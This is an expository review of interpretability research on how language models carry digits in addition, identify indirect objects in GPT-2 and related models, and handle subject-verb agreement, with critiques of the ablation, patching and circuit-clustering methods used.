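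An automated process then searched each model for components that fit the sub-tasks. For example, a head counted as computing the three-way label only if it attended to the right pair of digits and its outputs formed three clusters that matched the labels. All 27 of the accurate models that can add contained every required sub-task in a workable order, though different heads performed the sub-tasks in different models. In one five-digit model, keeping 48 of 152 components and setting the rest to their averages preserved 94% of the accuracy, while keeping a random set of 48 preserved none. Using patching instead of averages preserved only 62%.

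The random control is good evidence that the search found components that matter. It is weaker evidence that the labels are correct, because the search tested only for these sub-tasks. If a model divided the work differently, the search could fail, but it could not show what the other division was.

Earlier work hadn't shown that a model computes the final carry, after any columns that sum to nine have been resolved. In four models, Quirke and colleagues swapped activations between sums so that only the deciding carry changed. This changed only the answer digit that depended on that carry, and swaps between sums with the same carry didn't change the digit. When they moved the carry signal gradually from "no" to "yes", the output jumped from one digit to the next. Several heads deliver the signal redundantly, so no single one is necessary. Quirke and colleagues didn't find a head that selects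 which column decides the carry.

These experiments support the resolved carry, a yes-or-no quantity, more directly than they support the "uncertain" label. Quirke and colleagues also describe each column's signal as a yes-or-no carry, with cascades resolved only when the answer digit is due. The outputs of some heads form three clusters, but for other heads the researchers say a two-way reading would also fit. Writing down a correct left-to-right method requires the third label, but the model may store the information about nines in some other form.

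### Five subsets and two components

Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, divided whole sums instead of columns. He trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers with a total below 1,000. His main models produce all the answer digits at once, so they don't have to work from left to right. He sorted the sums into five subsets by where carries occur, ablated one component at a time by setting its output to zero, and measured the accuracy of each answer digit. The results for his two-layer models, averaged over six training runs, were:

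| Subset | Example | Hundreds digit, head ablated | Tens digit, head ablated | Hundreds digit, MLP ablated | Tens digit, MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 123 + 456 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Tens carry | 152 + 263 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Units carry, tens below 9 | 127 + 245 | 0.58 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Both carry | 157 + 265 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Units carry, tens equal 9 | 157 + 248 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.0 |

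The head is the more important of the two in the second layer. Without it, the models still got the right answer for every digit that needed a carried 1, but they also added a 1 to about half of the digits that didn't need it. Kruthoff concluded that this head helps to decide where a carry belongs and called it the decision head. When he ablated the MLP, which is in the last layer, digits that needed a carried 1 came out wrong, nearly always by exactly 1, so he concluded that the MLP adds the carried 1.

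Within each column of the table, the result depends almost entirely on whether that digit should receive a carry. The last two rows show no visible difference between a carry that comes directly from the next digit and one that passes through a nine. A separate yes-or-no division for each digit would have led to the same two conclusions.

Dividing the "no carry" subset by column sum, which ranges from 0 to 9, might have shown more. If the ablated models wrongly added a one mostly at sums of 8 and 9, the head would seem to help separate sums of nine from sums of ten. If they did so equally often at 2 and 3, it would look more like the head suppresses carrying in general. The averages also hide large differences between training runs. Where the ablated models had mixed results, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.38, so some of the six may have added the one nearly always and others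 hardly ever.

The head might also contribute a constant push against carrying while other components decide when to carry. Setting its output to zero would then remove the push, and the model would add too many ones but never too few, as in the table. Replacing the output with its average would keep the push and could distinguish this case from one in which the head makes the decision.

The finding about the MLP is firmer. In one model, Kruthoff selected about 86 MLP neurons (individual units in the MLP layer) because they were more active on the subsets with a carry than on the subset without one. Ablating them reduced accuracy to zero on sums that needed a carry and left accuracy on the other sums intact.

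The subsets group columns that sum to nine and receive no carry with columns that have smaller sums, so 152 + 243, whose tens digits sum to nine, counts simply as "no carry". But when Kruthoff plotted the two main directions in which the first layer's outputs vary, columns that sum to nine formed a separate group, giving the same three-way division that Quirke and colleagues use. He then used a similar code to label the activations of Llemma 7B, a language model trained for mathematics, and found signs of the same grouping.

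### Leaving carries out and testing them later

Most language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and researchers have no list of the sub-tasks such a model must perform. A common first step is to look for the carry directly. In *Addition in Four Movements* (2025), Yan trained linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a label from a model's activations) on Llama-3-8B-Instruct to detect whether each column had a carry. For each column, half the sums had one. From about layer 19 of 32, the probes were right nearly 100% of the time.

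A probe trained on yes-or-no labels can score high without detecting cascades. If the sums are otherwise random, a probe that detects only whether a column's own digits reach ten is right about 95% of the time, because cascades cause only about a tenth of all carries. A score close to 100% suggests that the probes also detected cascades. Separately scoring the columns whose digits sum to nine would test this directly.

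Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, wanted to know whether language models compute the units, tens and hundreds separately, even when a whole number such as 347 is a single token. To keep the columns from affecting one another, they began by excluding carries, using only three-digit sums in which no column reaches ten. About 13% of pairs of three-digit numbers meet this condition.

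Baeumel and colleagues looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one column. A neuron qualifies for the units circuit if it responds similarly to sums that share units digits, such as 157 + 431 and 237 + 361, and differently to sums with other units digits. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer belonged to one or another of these circuits. They then patched one circuit at a time. Patching the units circuit from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, 51% of such patches changed only the units digit in this way. The corresponding rates were 33% for the tens circuit and 68.5% for the hundreds circuit.

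Baeumel and colleagues then tested sums with carries. They again patched the units circuit of 347 + 231 = 578, but from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units sum to 12. The answer should become 582 if the circuit contains the carry as well as the digit, and 572 if it contains only the digit. Across 200 such pairs, the probability of the answer without the carry rose much more than that of the answer with it. The same happened when they patched the tens circuit to bring in a carry to the hundreds. They conclude that the digit circuits work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry.

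The result does show that the neurons Baeumel and colleagues selected convey the digit without most of the carry, but the selection made this outcome more likely. On sums without carries, a neuron that responds only to a carry is always inactive, so it can't distinguish one pair of digits from another and isn't selected. The units circuit therefore couldn't include such neurons, even if the model normally uses them alongside the rest of the circuit. If the researchers had also selected neurons on sums with carries, the circuits might have looked less independent. They might also have found the mechanism that handles the carry, which their experiment didn't identify.

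### Heuristics or trigonometry?

Two other studies of pretrained models use no carry category at all, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions about how the models add.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models rely on a "bag of heuristics" for arithmetic rather than a single method. They tested Llama 3 8B on all four basic operations, using numbers from 0 to 1,000. About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic behaviour. Because about 45% of the important neurons were specific to one operation, the researchers analysed each operation as a separate circuit.

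They then plotted each neuron's activation on a grid, with one number along each side. Many neurons were active in a recognisable region, such as where the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, or where the first number was even. Nikankin and colleagues defined types of heuristic from these patterns by eye. An algorithm then assigned a neuron to a type if its most activating prompts overlapped enough with the prompts that the type should cover. This classified 91% of the important neurons. The same problem can belong to several of these categories. For example, 226 − 68 = 158 has an even first number and a result between 150 and 180. On their account, each matching neuron slightly raises the score of suitable answers, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

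Nikankin and colleagues found that their neuron types predict which problems a group of neurons affects. When they ablated all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that matched the type, and by less on problems that didn't. However, they acknowledge that they defined the types by patterns people can recognise, which may not be the ones the model uses.

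Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, find a single method in models of similar size. They studied addition on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number a by nine values:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair gives a position on a dial with T marks, and the first value grows steadily with a. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a helix. To add two numbers, the model combines their positions as if turning the dials. On the dial with ten marks, 7 is seven tenths of a turn and 5 is five tenths. They add up to twelve tenths, which is the same position as 2, the correct units digit. On the dial with a hundred marks, 27 and 45 end at 72. The steadily growing value can distinguish 98 from 198, which share a position on every dial. This method has no separate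 step for carrying, so it doesn't need to treat sums with a carry differently from sums without one.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with the values their formula gives. In GPT-J, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations. At the last token, the activations fitted a helix for a + b. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build this helix, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. They couldn't isolate the step that turns the helices for a and b into the one for a + b.

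The input range explains part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and Tegmark saw a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so their findings for smaller numbers may not apply to larger ones. Their range also makes two kinds of neuron hard to tell apart. A neuron whose activation repeats every 100 and peaks at 165 should also peak at 65, 265 and 365, while a neuron that responds to sums between 150 and 180 should have only one peak. Sums of two numbers below 100 stop at 198, so only the peaks at 65 and 165 can appear. Testing numbers up to 1,000 would separate the two kinds of neuron much better.

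But the range can't explain everything. Both studies include GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and much of their evidence may come from the same kinds of neuron described in different ways. Suppose a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 4)/5), where s is the sum. It peaks when s is 4, 9, 14 and so on. Kantamneni and Tegmark would correctly record a wave with period 5. Nikankin and colleagues, who reduce each neuron to the region where it is most active, would be equally correct to record a heuristic for sums that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

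The larger difference is the unit of analysis. Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe what a whole layer's activations represent. A set of neurons that each respond to a region could together build the helix for a + b, the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. The two accounts conflict only over whether the model assembles one representation of the sum and then reads the answer from it, or whether the neurons promote answers independently. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results at the last token support a shared representation, at least for small numbers in GPT-J. The evidence was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and they allow that the method they describe may be one of several that a model combines.

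Baeumel and colleagues offer a third description of such neurons, suggesting that the heuristics may be fragments of digit-by-digit addition. In a small, informal check, they found that heuristic neurons tended to belong to the digit circuit that their pattern suggests. For example, a neuron for even results was in the units circuit, and one for results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds circuit.

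Their carry-free data can't test well whether the neuron responds to the size of the result or to the pair of hundreds digits, because without carries, a result is in the 900s exactly when the hundreds digits sum to 9. With carries, the two can differ, as in 458 + 463 = 921, where the hundreds digits sum to only 8. If the neuron is active on this sum, it responds to the size of the result, and otherwise to the pair of hundreds digits.

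### What carry errors reveal about larger models

Models' mistakes provide evidence about carrying even when nobody can inspect their activations. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several leading models from 2025 to add pairs of random numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer. Two types of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. The other is the close carry error, where the model carries when a column's total, including any carry it receives, is 9, or doesn't carry when the total is 10. Claude mostly made close carry errors, while the other two models mostly misaligned the numbers.

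About 20% of columns in random sums are close carries. Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries to see whether mistakes on them are related. If a model fails on each with the same probability p, independently of the others, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02 and n = 15, that is 74%. The position of the first mistake often followed this formula closely, though several models made fewer mistakes on the last close carry. Long cascades are too rare in such data to affect the result much. Even in a 75-digit sum, the chance that a carry crosses four or more nines is about 0.3%.

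Errors around 9 and 10 might mean that models treat the carry as a matter of degree. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu et al., 2026) proposes this for Qwen3-4B, which it studies on sums of three ten-digit numbers. In this account, the model estimates a "carry potential" at each digit and then rounds it down. The potential is the sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the one after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens sum to 14 and the units to 11, so the potential at the hundreds digit is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1.

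Slight noise in the estimate could make the model miss the carry at 1.03, but not at 1.51. With an invented noise level of 0.05 (one standard deviation), 27% of estimates for 1.03 would fall below 1, and the model would miss the carry. When Wen and colleagues mapped the last layer's activations in two dimensions, the potential changed smoothly across the map, and errors lay mostly in the gaps between groups of correct answers. This shows that the activations contain a graded signal, but not that the model rounds it to get the carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026) also reports a graded form in small multiplication models, where carries can reach 30 and appear as angles on a ring.

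The three-way label and the carry potential make different predictions about which sums are hard. In 355 + 248, the tens sum to 9 and the units to 13. In 361 + 242, the tens sum to 10 and the units to 3. Both sums equal 603 and have a carry potential of 1.03 at the hundreds digit. A model that uses carry potentials should therefore miss the carry about equally often in both, whereas one that uses three-way labels should miss it more often in 355 + 248, because only that sum contains an uncertain column. Bie and colleagues count the tens column as a close carry with a total of 10 in both cases, so their results can't distinguish the two accounts unless someone re-sorts the errors by the sum of the column's own digits.

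## Does the circuit for identifying an indirect object depend on the sentence template?

Researchers who study language tasks usually generate their prompts from templates, so the template is an obvious way to sort the prompts. IOI templates vary in their wording, for example "When Mary and John went to the store" or "While Mary and John were working at the store", and in the order of the two names. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the right answer is Mary, the name that comes first. Researchers call this order ABBA, where A is the indirect object (Mary) and B is the giver (John), because the names in the finished sentence are Mary, John, John, Mary. If the sentence begins "When John and Mary" instead, the order is BABA, but the answer is still Mary.

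GPT-2 small's computation depends on the order in which the two names first appear, although the first description of its circuit pooled the two orders. One can solve the task without using the order, by eliminating the repeated name.

### The original circuit

Wang and colleagues wrote each of their 15 wordings in both orders and looked for one circuit. In that circuit, Duplicate Token Heads detect at the second "John" that the name is repeated, and S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject, here the giver) use that signal to steer the Name Mover Heads away from John. The S-Inhibition and Name Mover Heads both act at the final "to".

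The S-Inhibition Heads can steer the Name Movers in two ways. They can pass on the name to avoid, "John", or the position to avoid, which is wherever John first appeared. Only the position depends on the name order. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues patched in the S-Inhibition Heads' output from altered sentences. To reverse the position signal, for example, they took it from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, which turns ABBA into BABA or the other way round. The average logit differences in favour of the right name were:

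| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone lowered the logit difference by about 4.5, while reversing the name signal alone lowered it by about 1.8. Wang and colleagues found that a simple sum fits the table fairly well:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

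Each signal counts as 1 if unchanged and −1 if reversed, and a random name counts as 0.

The two orders share these heads, but the heads' output for one order is wrong for the other. If researchers patch the output from a BABA sentence into the matching ABBA sentence, GPT-2 small's predictions favor John on average. The published circuit doesn't show this difference because a circuit lists components and connections but not what they transmit.

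### Scoring the two orders separately

Miller and colleagues split the dataset by name order and tested the published circuit on each half. The circuit consistently recovered more of the model's logit difference on BABA sentences than on ABBA sentences, so its overall score of 87% averages two different results.

They don't explain the gap. The circuit may contain more of what the model uses for BABA than for ABBA. When Wang and colleagues removed certain sets of heads from both the circuit and the full model, the two logit differences ended up as much as 3.09 apart, which is evidence that the circuit is incomplete. But a gap in faithfulness could also arise if the circuit were equally complete for both orders and the ablation damaged one more than the other.

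Miller and colleagues also changed how the score is averaged. Wang and colleagues had averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 6 and 1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 4.5 and 1.5. Averaging the logit differences first gives 3 / 3.5, or 86%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

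This choice affects how much each category counts. Averaging first gives more weight to sentences on which the model strongly prefers the right name. If those were mostly BABA sentences, BABA would dominate the score even in a dataset with equal numbers of both orders. Averaging percentages weights every sentence equally, but a few sentences with a tiny logit difference can produce enormous scores. Reporting the two orders separately keeps one from dominating the other but doesn't prevent these extreme scores.

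### Repeating the indirect object

The crossing-out procedure still works when the names are swapped, but it fails when the indirect object is repeated. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary felt well. John gave an apple to", both names occur twice, so crossing out every repeated name leaves no answer. A model that followed the procedure literally would have to guess and would be right about half the time.

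Wang and colleagues tried sentences like this on GPT-2 small. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated the giver instead, the model did slightly better than on ordinary sentences, so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause. The repetition clearly hurts, as expected from the circuit, but the model still prefers the right name in most cases.

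They couldn't say how it does so. The S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the IOI sentences nor the reference sentences used for ablation repeat the indirect object, so the original inputs left out the case that would have tested the crossing-out account.

Researchers have since searched for circuits on such sentences, which they call DoubleIO if the indirect object occurs twice before the gap and TripleIO if it occurs three times. In GPT-2 small, they found the whole original circuit both times, plus 10 edges for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. This is the main evidence that the model has one flexible circuit for the task. If it had a separate circuit for each kind of sentence, a different one would likely appear on sentences where the supposed algorithm fails.

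When the circuit reuses all the same heads, they may do the same thing as before, with the new edges supplying extra information, or they may do something different with what they receive. We can't tell which from a list of heads and edges.

Transfer tests give less evidence of a single shared circuit. Rai and colleagues made seven variants of IOI, including ABBA, BABA, sentences with three people, and a "filler" variant that repeats the indirect object much as DoubleIO does, and compared seven pairs of them in GPT-2 small. In six pairs, the circuit from one variant worked on the other but not vice versa, and in the seventh, neither circuit worked on the other variant. At least one circuit in each pair therefore lost more faithfulness than resampling the test prompts would explain, even when the pair was ABBA and BABA or ordinary sentences and the filler variant. Each circuit had about 1,600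 edges, 5% of the model's total, so the circuits probably didn't fail because they were too small.

One-way transfer is compatible with a shared circuit that has some additions. A circuit with the extra DoubleIO edges should also handle ordinary sentences, but a circuit found on ordinary sentences would lack those edges. Failure in both directions is harder to explain this way. Across GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 4 of 21 IOI comparisons failed in both directions and only 3 succeeded in both. The failures include a change from names to labels such as "Person X", which does not change the sentence's grammar.

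Another variant, the passive sentence "John was given a drink by", belongs with the others only if the task is to name the person who hasn't been mentioned again. The right answer is Mary, but she is the giver rather than the indirect object. If a circuit failed on this sentence, the model might have two mechanisms for IOI, or the researchers might have put two tasks under one name.

### Tracing one circuit per prompt

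All these comparisons start from categories that people chose. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, researchers at Boston University instead traced a circuit for each prompt and then checked which circuits were alike. They used the same 15 wordings as Wang and colleagues in both name orders, with 100 sentences for each combination, or 3,000 in total. They kept only the prompts that a model answered correctly.

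Their method, ACC++, explains why a head attends from one token to another, for example from the final "to" to "Mary". A head scores each pair of tokens by comparing their vectors:

score = x_toᵀ Ω x_Mary

Here x_to and x_Mary are the contents of the residual stream at the two tokens, and Ω is a matrix set during training. Singular value decomposition splits Ω into separate channels, 64 per head in GPT-2 small. Each channel pairs one direction at the attending token with one direction at the attended token, and the score rises when the two tokens have matching components in those directions.

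Because the residual stream is a sum, ACC++ can also split each token's vector into the parts written by each earlier component. The part that one component writes into one channel is a candidate signal. The method estimates how much each candidate contributes to the head's attention, then removes the largest contributors until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed signals become edges of the circuit. ACC++ starts with the components that directly raise the right answer's logit and repeats the procedure for every attention head it reaches as it traces back to the input. In GPT-2 small, an IOI circuit has 154 edges on average.

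ACC++ needs no corrupted prompt, so its result doesn't depend on the choice of comparison sentence, but it does depend on the threshold, which the Boston researchers set by a rule of thumb. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP layer to write a signal, so any difference between templates that arises there would be missing from the circuit.

The researchers defined the distance between two prompts as 1 minus the Jaccard index of their circuits. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the closest groups of circuits, without using the template labels. For GPT-2 small, this produced two clean clusters, one for ABBA and one for BABA. Within each cluster, the wording made no clear difference.

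The same procedure on Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, gave many small clusters that matched the wording, with little sign of a division by name order. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, neither wording nor name order matched the clusters well. ABBA and BABA prompts tended to separate, but several clusters included both orders and more than one wording.

The clusters depend on how finely the researchers describe a circuit. They tried three descriptions: a list of components, a list of edges, and a list of edges with the channel each one uses. Suppose two circuits contain the same heads P, Q and R, and in both, P and Q send signals to R. The first two descriptions would treat these circuits as identical, but the third would separate them if P used a different channel in each.

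| Description | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | P, Q, R | P, Q, R | 1 |
| Edges | P→R, Q→R | P→R, Q→R | 1 |
| Edges with channels | P→R on 3, Q→R on 7 | P→R on 3, Q→R on 12 | 0.33 |

The circuits are identical under the first two descriptions and mostly different under the third. In the real data, finer descriptions made the templates easier to tell apart. The clean clusters in GPT-2 small and Pythia come from the finest description, which is much more detailed than the lists of heads and edges used for DoubleIO. So GPT-2 small can use the same heads across sentences and still have two families of circuits.

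### How one head serves both orders

The Boston researchers represented each GPT-2 cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in it. These circuits differed mainly at head 9 in layer 9, one of Wang and colleagues' Name Movers. The head copies the right name in both orders, but it receives different signals at the final "to" in each.

A typical BABA prompt is "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to". The correct answer, Kelly, is the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers label "second item in a parallel pair". Head (8,6), one of the S-Inhibition Heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to". Head (9,9) attends to "Kelly" because the two signals match, then copies the name to the output. In this account, the inhibition head steers attention away from Jack by directing it to the second name in the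 pair.

The typical ABBA prompt is "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". The right answer, Justin, comes first, so it can't be the second item. Head (9,9) relies on more general signals about sentence structure, with labels such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Other inputs to the head are the same in both name orders. For example, the same five MLP layers mark the right answer as a proper noun, which also helps the head find it.

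The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote these labels after seeing other texts in which the same signals were strong. For the signal from head (8,6), many of those texts were computer code in which y follows x, or a2 follows a1. These examples are better evidence than IOI sentences alone, because they show that the signal responds to quite different kinds of second items. The label for ABBA is much vaguer and could cover several unrelated functions. The Boston researchers call the interpretations suggestive. In their wider automated test, 63% of GPT-2 small's signals had a label that distinguished their strongest examples from random text.

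The two typical prompts differ in wording as well as name order. One begins with "Then" and the other with "While", and only the BABA prompt has an earlier "to", in "went to the garden". The clustering suggests that wording matters little in GPT-2 small, but a fairer comparison would use the same sentence twice and swap only the first two names.

For each circuit, the researchers added up the signals reaching head (9,9) at the final "to". The two totals had a negative cosine similarity, so they point in partly opposite directions. (A value of 1 would mean the same direction, and 0 would mean unrelated ones.) We would expect this if the head received a single pointer with two settings, "first name" and "second name", rather than two unrelated signals. Wang and colleagues' patching experiment is consistent with this, because a pointer taken from a prompt with the names in the other order made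 the model give the wrong name a higher probability than the right one.

But a pointer that only changed sign wouldn't produce two clusters. The clustering is based on which channels a circuit uses and ignores the sign of the signals in them, so a reversed signal from the same component in the same channel would count as identical. The clean split means that the two orders also differ in some of their connections or channels. The similarity between the signals at the attended name was near zero, which also suggests more than a reversal.

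Different heads sometimes do the same job. Head (3,2) in the BABA circuit receives nearly the same signals at the attending token as head (4,7) in the ABBA circuit. The two orders therefore differ here if we compare heads, but are similar if we compare signals. Neither comparison is simply a stricter version of the other.

### When one extra word makes a new cluster

Pythia's clusters seem to reflect a smaller difference. The Boston researchers compared a typical circuit for "were working at the store" with one for "were commuting to the station". Most heads received closely matching signals in both. One clear difference was that head (4,5) was also active at the final "to" in the second circuit.

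The second sentence contains "to" twice, once before the station and once before the missing name. The head receives a signal that marks the second "to" as coming before a noun phrase, and the researchers suggest that this helps the model tell the two apart. If so, the wording adds a small extra step, after which the model finds the name in much the same way as usual. It would be odd to call this a second mechanism for identifying the indirect object, even though the clustering separates the prompts. An easy way to check is to change "commuting to the station" to "waiting at the station" and see whether the extra activity disappears.

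The same team also translated IOI sentences into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages. The circuits grouped first by name order, then by language. So mGPT appears to use some signals that depend on name order in all four languages, and others specific to one language. Gemma-2 2B again differed, with circuits that grouped by language but not by name order. In both models, languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

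### One mechanism or several?

Some of the disagreement comes from how people describe the task. The crossing-out procedure doesn't use name order, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) gives an algorithm for IOI whose only internal variable is name order. This algorithm checks whether the giver was introduced first or second, then outputs the name in the other position.

Both algorithms give the right answer on every ordinary IOI sentence, so accuracy on the original dataset can't show which one is closer to what the model does. Sentences that repeat the indirect object can help, because crossing out repeats fails on them, while the name-order algorithm still works if it uses only who was introduced first and who gives the object. GPT-2 small's 77% is between the 50% expected from guessing and the name-order algorithm's expected near-perfect score. The model has a strong position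 signal and a weaker name signal, so it may be combining something like both algorithms.

Under the name-order algorithm, ABBA and BABA are two values of one variable in a single mechanism. That mechanism would send different signals to head (9,9) for the two orders, so a difference in those signals is not evidence of two mechanisms. The case for two mechanisms depends on how the model computes the variable's value. If it identifies Kelly as the second of a pair but finds Justin through unrelated cues, then two computations feed one shared copying step. The separate clusters support this, as does the failure of at least one circuit to transfer between the orders, but the ABBA labels are too vague to describe the second computation well.

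The evidence from GPT-2 small fits a circuit in which both orders use the same final heads but reach them by partly different routes. Disabling head (9,9) would probably affect both orders, while removing the "second item" signal should mainly harm performance on BABA. The Boston researchers ablated groups of signals and often saw an effect on IOI performance, but that doesn't show whether this signal matters for only one order.

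Even a firm answer for GPT-2 small wouldn't be enough to decide how to sort prompts for another model. The main division in GPT-2 small is between the name orders ABBA and BABA, so sorting by name order would suit it. In Pythia-160M, the wording matters most, and sorting by name order would give two datasets that each mix 15 wordings. Sorting by wording would suit Pythia-160M, but for GPT-2 small it would give 15 datasets that each mix both name orders.

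## Do models divide grammatical constructions as linguists do?

Swapping the two names in an IOI sentence doesn't change its grammar. When researchers study grammar itself, they can sort prompts by construction, and linguistics supplies the categories. The case they have studied most is subject-verb agreement, for example in these three constructions:

- simple: "The athlete confuses"
- across a prepositional phrase: "The mother behind the cars approves"
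- across a relative clause: "The farmer that the parents love confuses"

A linguist would normally describe all three sentences with one rule, that the verb agrees with the main noun of the subject regardless of what comes between them. A cruder rule, that the verb agrees with the nearest noun, gives the right verb in the first sentence but wrongly gives "approve" in the second. Even a model that always chooses the right verb may compute it differently across the three sentences.

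### When one adverb changes the pattern

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, compared six constructions in several sizes of GPT-2 and two other models. They wanted to know which neurons convey the subject's number. For each neuron, they recorded its activation on a sentence with the subject's number swapped ("The athletes" for "The athlete") and patched that value into the original sentence. With y for the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one, the neuron's effect is

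effect = y_after / y_before − 1

If patching one neuron raises y from 0.02 to 0.03, for example, its effect is 0.5. Finlayson and colleagues averaged the effects of the top 5% of neurons in each layer and found two patterns in GPT-2:

| Construction | Example | Effect by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete (confuses) | Rises to the top layers |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers (like) | Rises to the top layers |
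| Across one adverb | The kids gently (admire) | Peaks in upper-middle layers, then falls to zero |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately (avoids) | Same |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars (approves) | Same |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love (confuses) | Same |

They inferred two mechanisms, one of which works only when the subject is right next to the verb. A linguist wouldn't divide the constructions this way. The second sentence contains a relative clause and a misleading noun, "friend", yet it has the same pattern as the simplest sentence. Adding a single adverb barely changes the grammar but produces the other pattern. The number of words between the subject and verb doesn't explain the split either, since one word has much the same effect as four.

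The architecture may explain much of this difference. GPT-2 predicts each word from the position of the word before. After "The athlete", that is the subject's own position, so the subject's number is already available there. After "The kids gently", the model predicts from "gently", and attention heads have to bring the number over from "kids". After that, neurons at "kids" no longer influence the verb, and in the last layer they can't, because no attention follows. If Finlayson and colleagues patched neurons at the subject's position, as the fall to zero suggests, the second pattern had to end at zero whatever the model had learned. The two patterns would then show that the model needs an extra step when a word separates subject and verb, but not that it computes the subject's number differently.

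One of the other models, XLNet, showed the second pattern in all six constructions. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that training on many different word orders kept it from developing two mechanisms. But XLNet also predicts a word from a placeholder at that word's own position, so information about the subject's number has to move to the verb's position even when subject and verb are adjacent. This could produce the same result.

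The six constructions divide differently when grouped by how strongly GPT-2 prefers the right verb. The preference was stronger with adverbs than in simple sentences, and weaker when a prepositional phrase or relative clause came between the subject and the verb. By this measure, sentences with adverbs ("The kids gently") belong with simple sentences ("The athlete").

Finlayson and colleagues also report that the overlap in important neurons between constructions matches human intuitions about which constructions are similar. To represent those intuitions, they scored similarity on seven features, including whether a sentence has a relative clause and how far the verb is from its subject. Their first version scored agreement within a relative clause as very similar to agreement across one, which they considered unlike human judgement, so they doubled the weight of distance. They also compared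 the scores with whichever layer of each model matched them best. Both choices make the match weaker evidence that GPT-2 has a linguist's categories.

### Two groups of templates

Wu and colleagues found their two groups of templates, which share almost no edges in GPT-2 small, by testing a wider range of constructions. They used 15 sentence frames, each in a singular and a plural version. They scored edges for each prompt with their own method, CEAP, which resembles EAP-IG but weights the gradient at each step by how far the activation moves in that step, instead of weighting all steps equally. They then chose a circuit size at which faithfulness differed from 1 by less than 0.2 on average.

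Wu and colleagues don't discuss what the templates in each group have in common. The 15 frames can be sorted by whether they contain a relative clause, as a linguist might do, or by whether the subject is next to the missing verb:

| | Subject next to the verb | Subject separated from the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Relative clause | "The teachers that the parent" (4 frames) | "The teacher that the parents like" (5 frames) |
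| No relative clause | "The teacher" (2 frames) | "The teacher next to the parents" (4 frames) |

The model's groups should match the rows if they follow this grammatical distinction, and the columns if they follow position, as the results of Finlayson and colleagues suggest they will. The grammatical division puts "The teachers that the parent" with "The teacher that the parents like", while the division by position puts it with "The teacher".

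The two prompts that Wu and colleagues compare in detail can't decide between these divisions, because they differ in both respects. One is "The senators like to watch television shows and", which has no relative clause and a distant subject. The other is "The teachers the parent", where the missing verb is inside a relative clause and right after its subject. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, which means that they share 164. Wu and colleagues tried each circuit on both prompts and measured the probability of the right verb forms minus that of the wrong ones:

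| | "The senators like to..." | "The teachers the parent" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Prompt's own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
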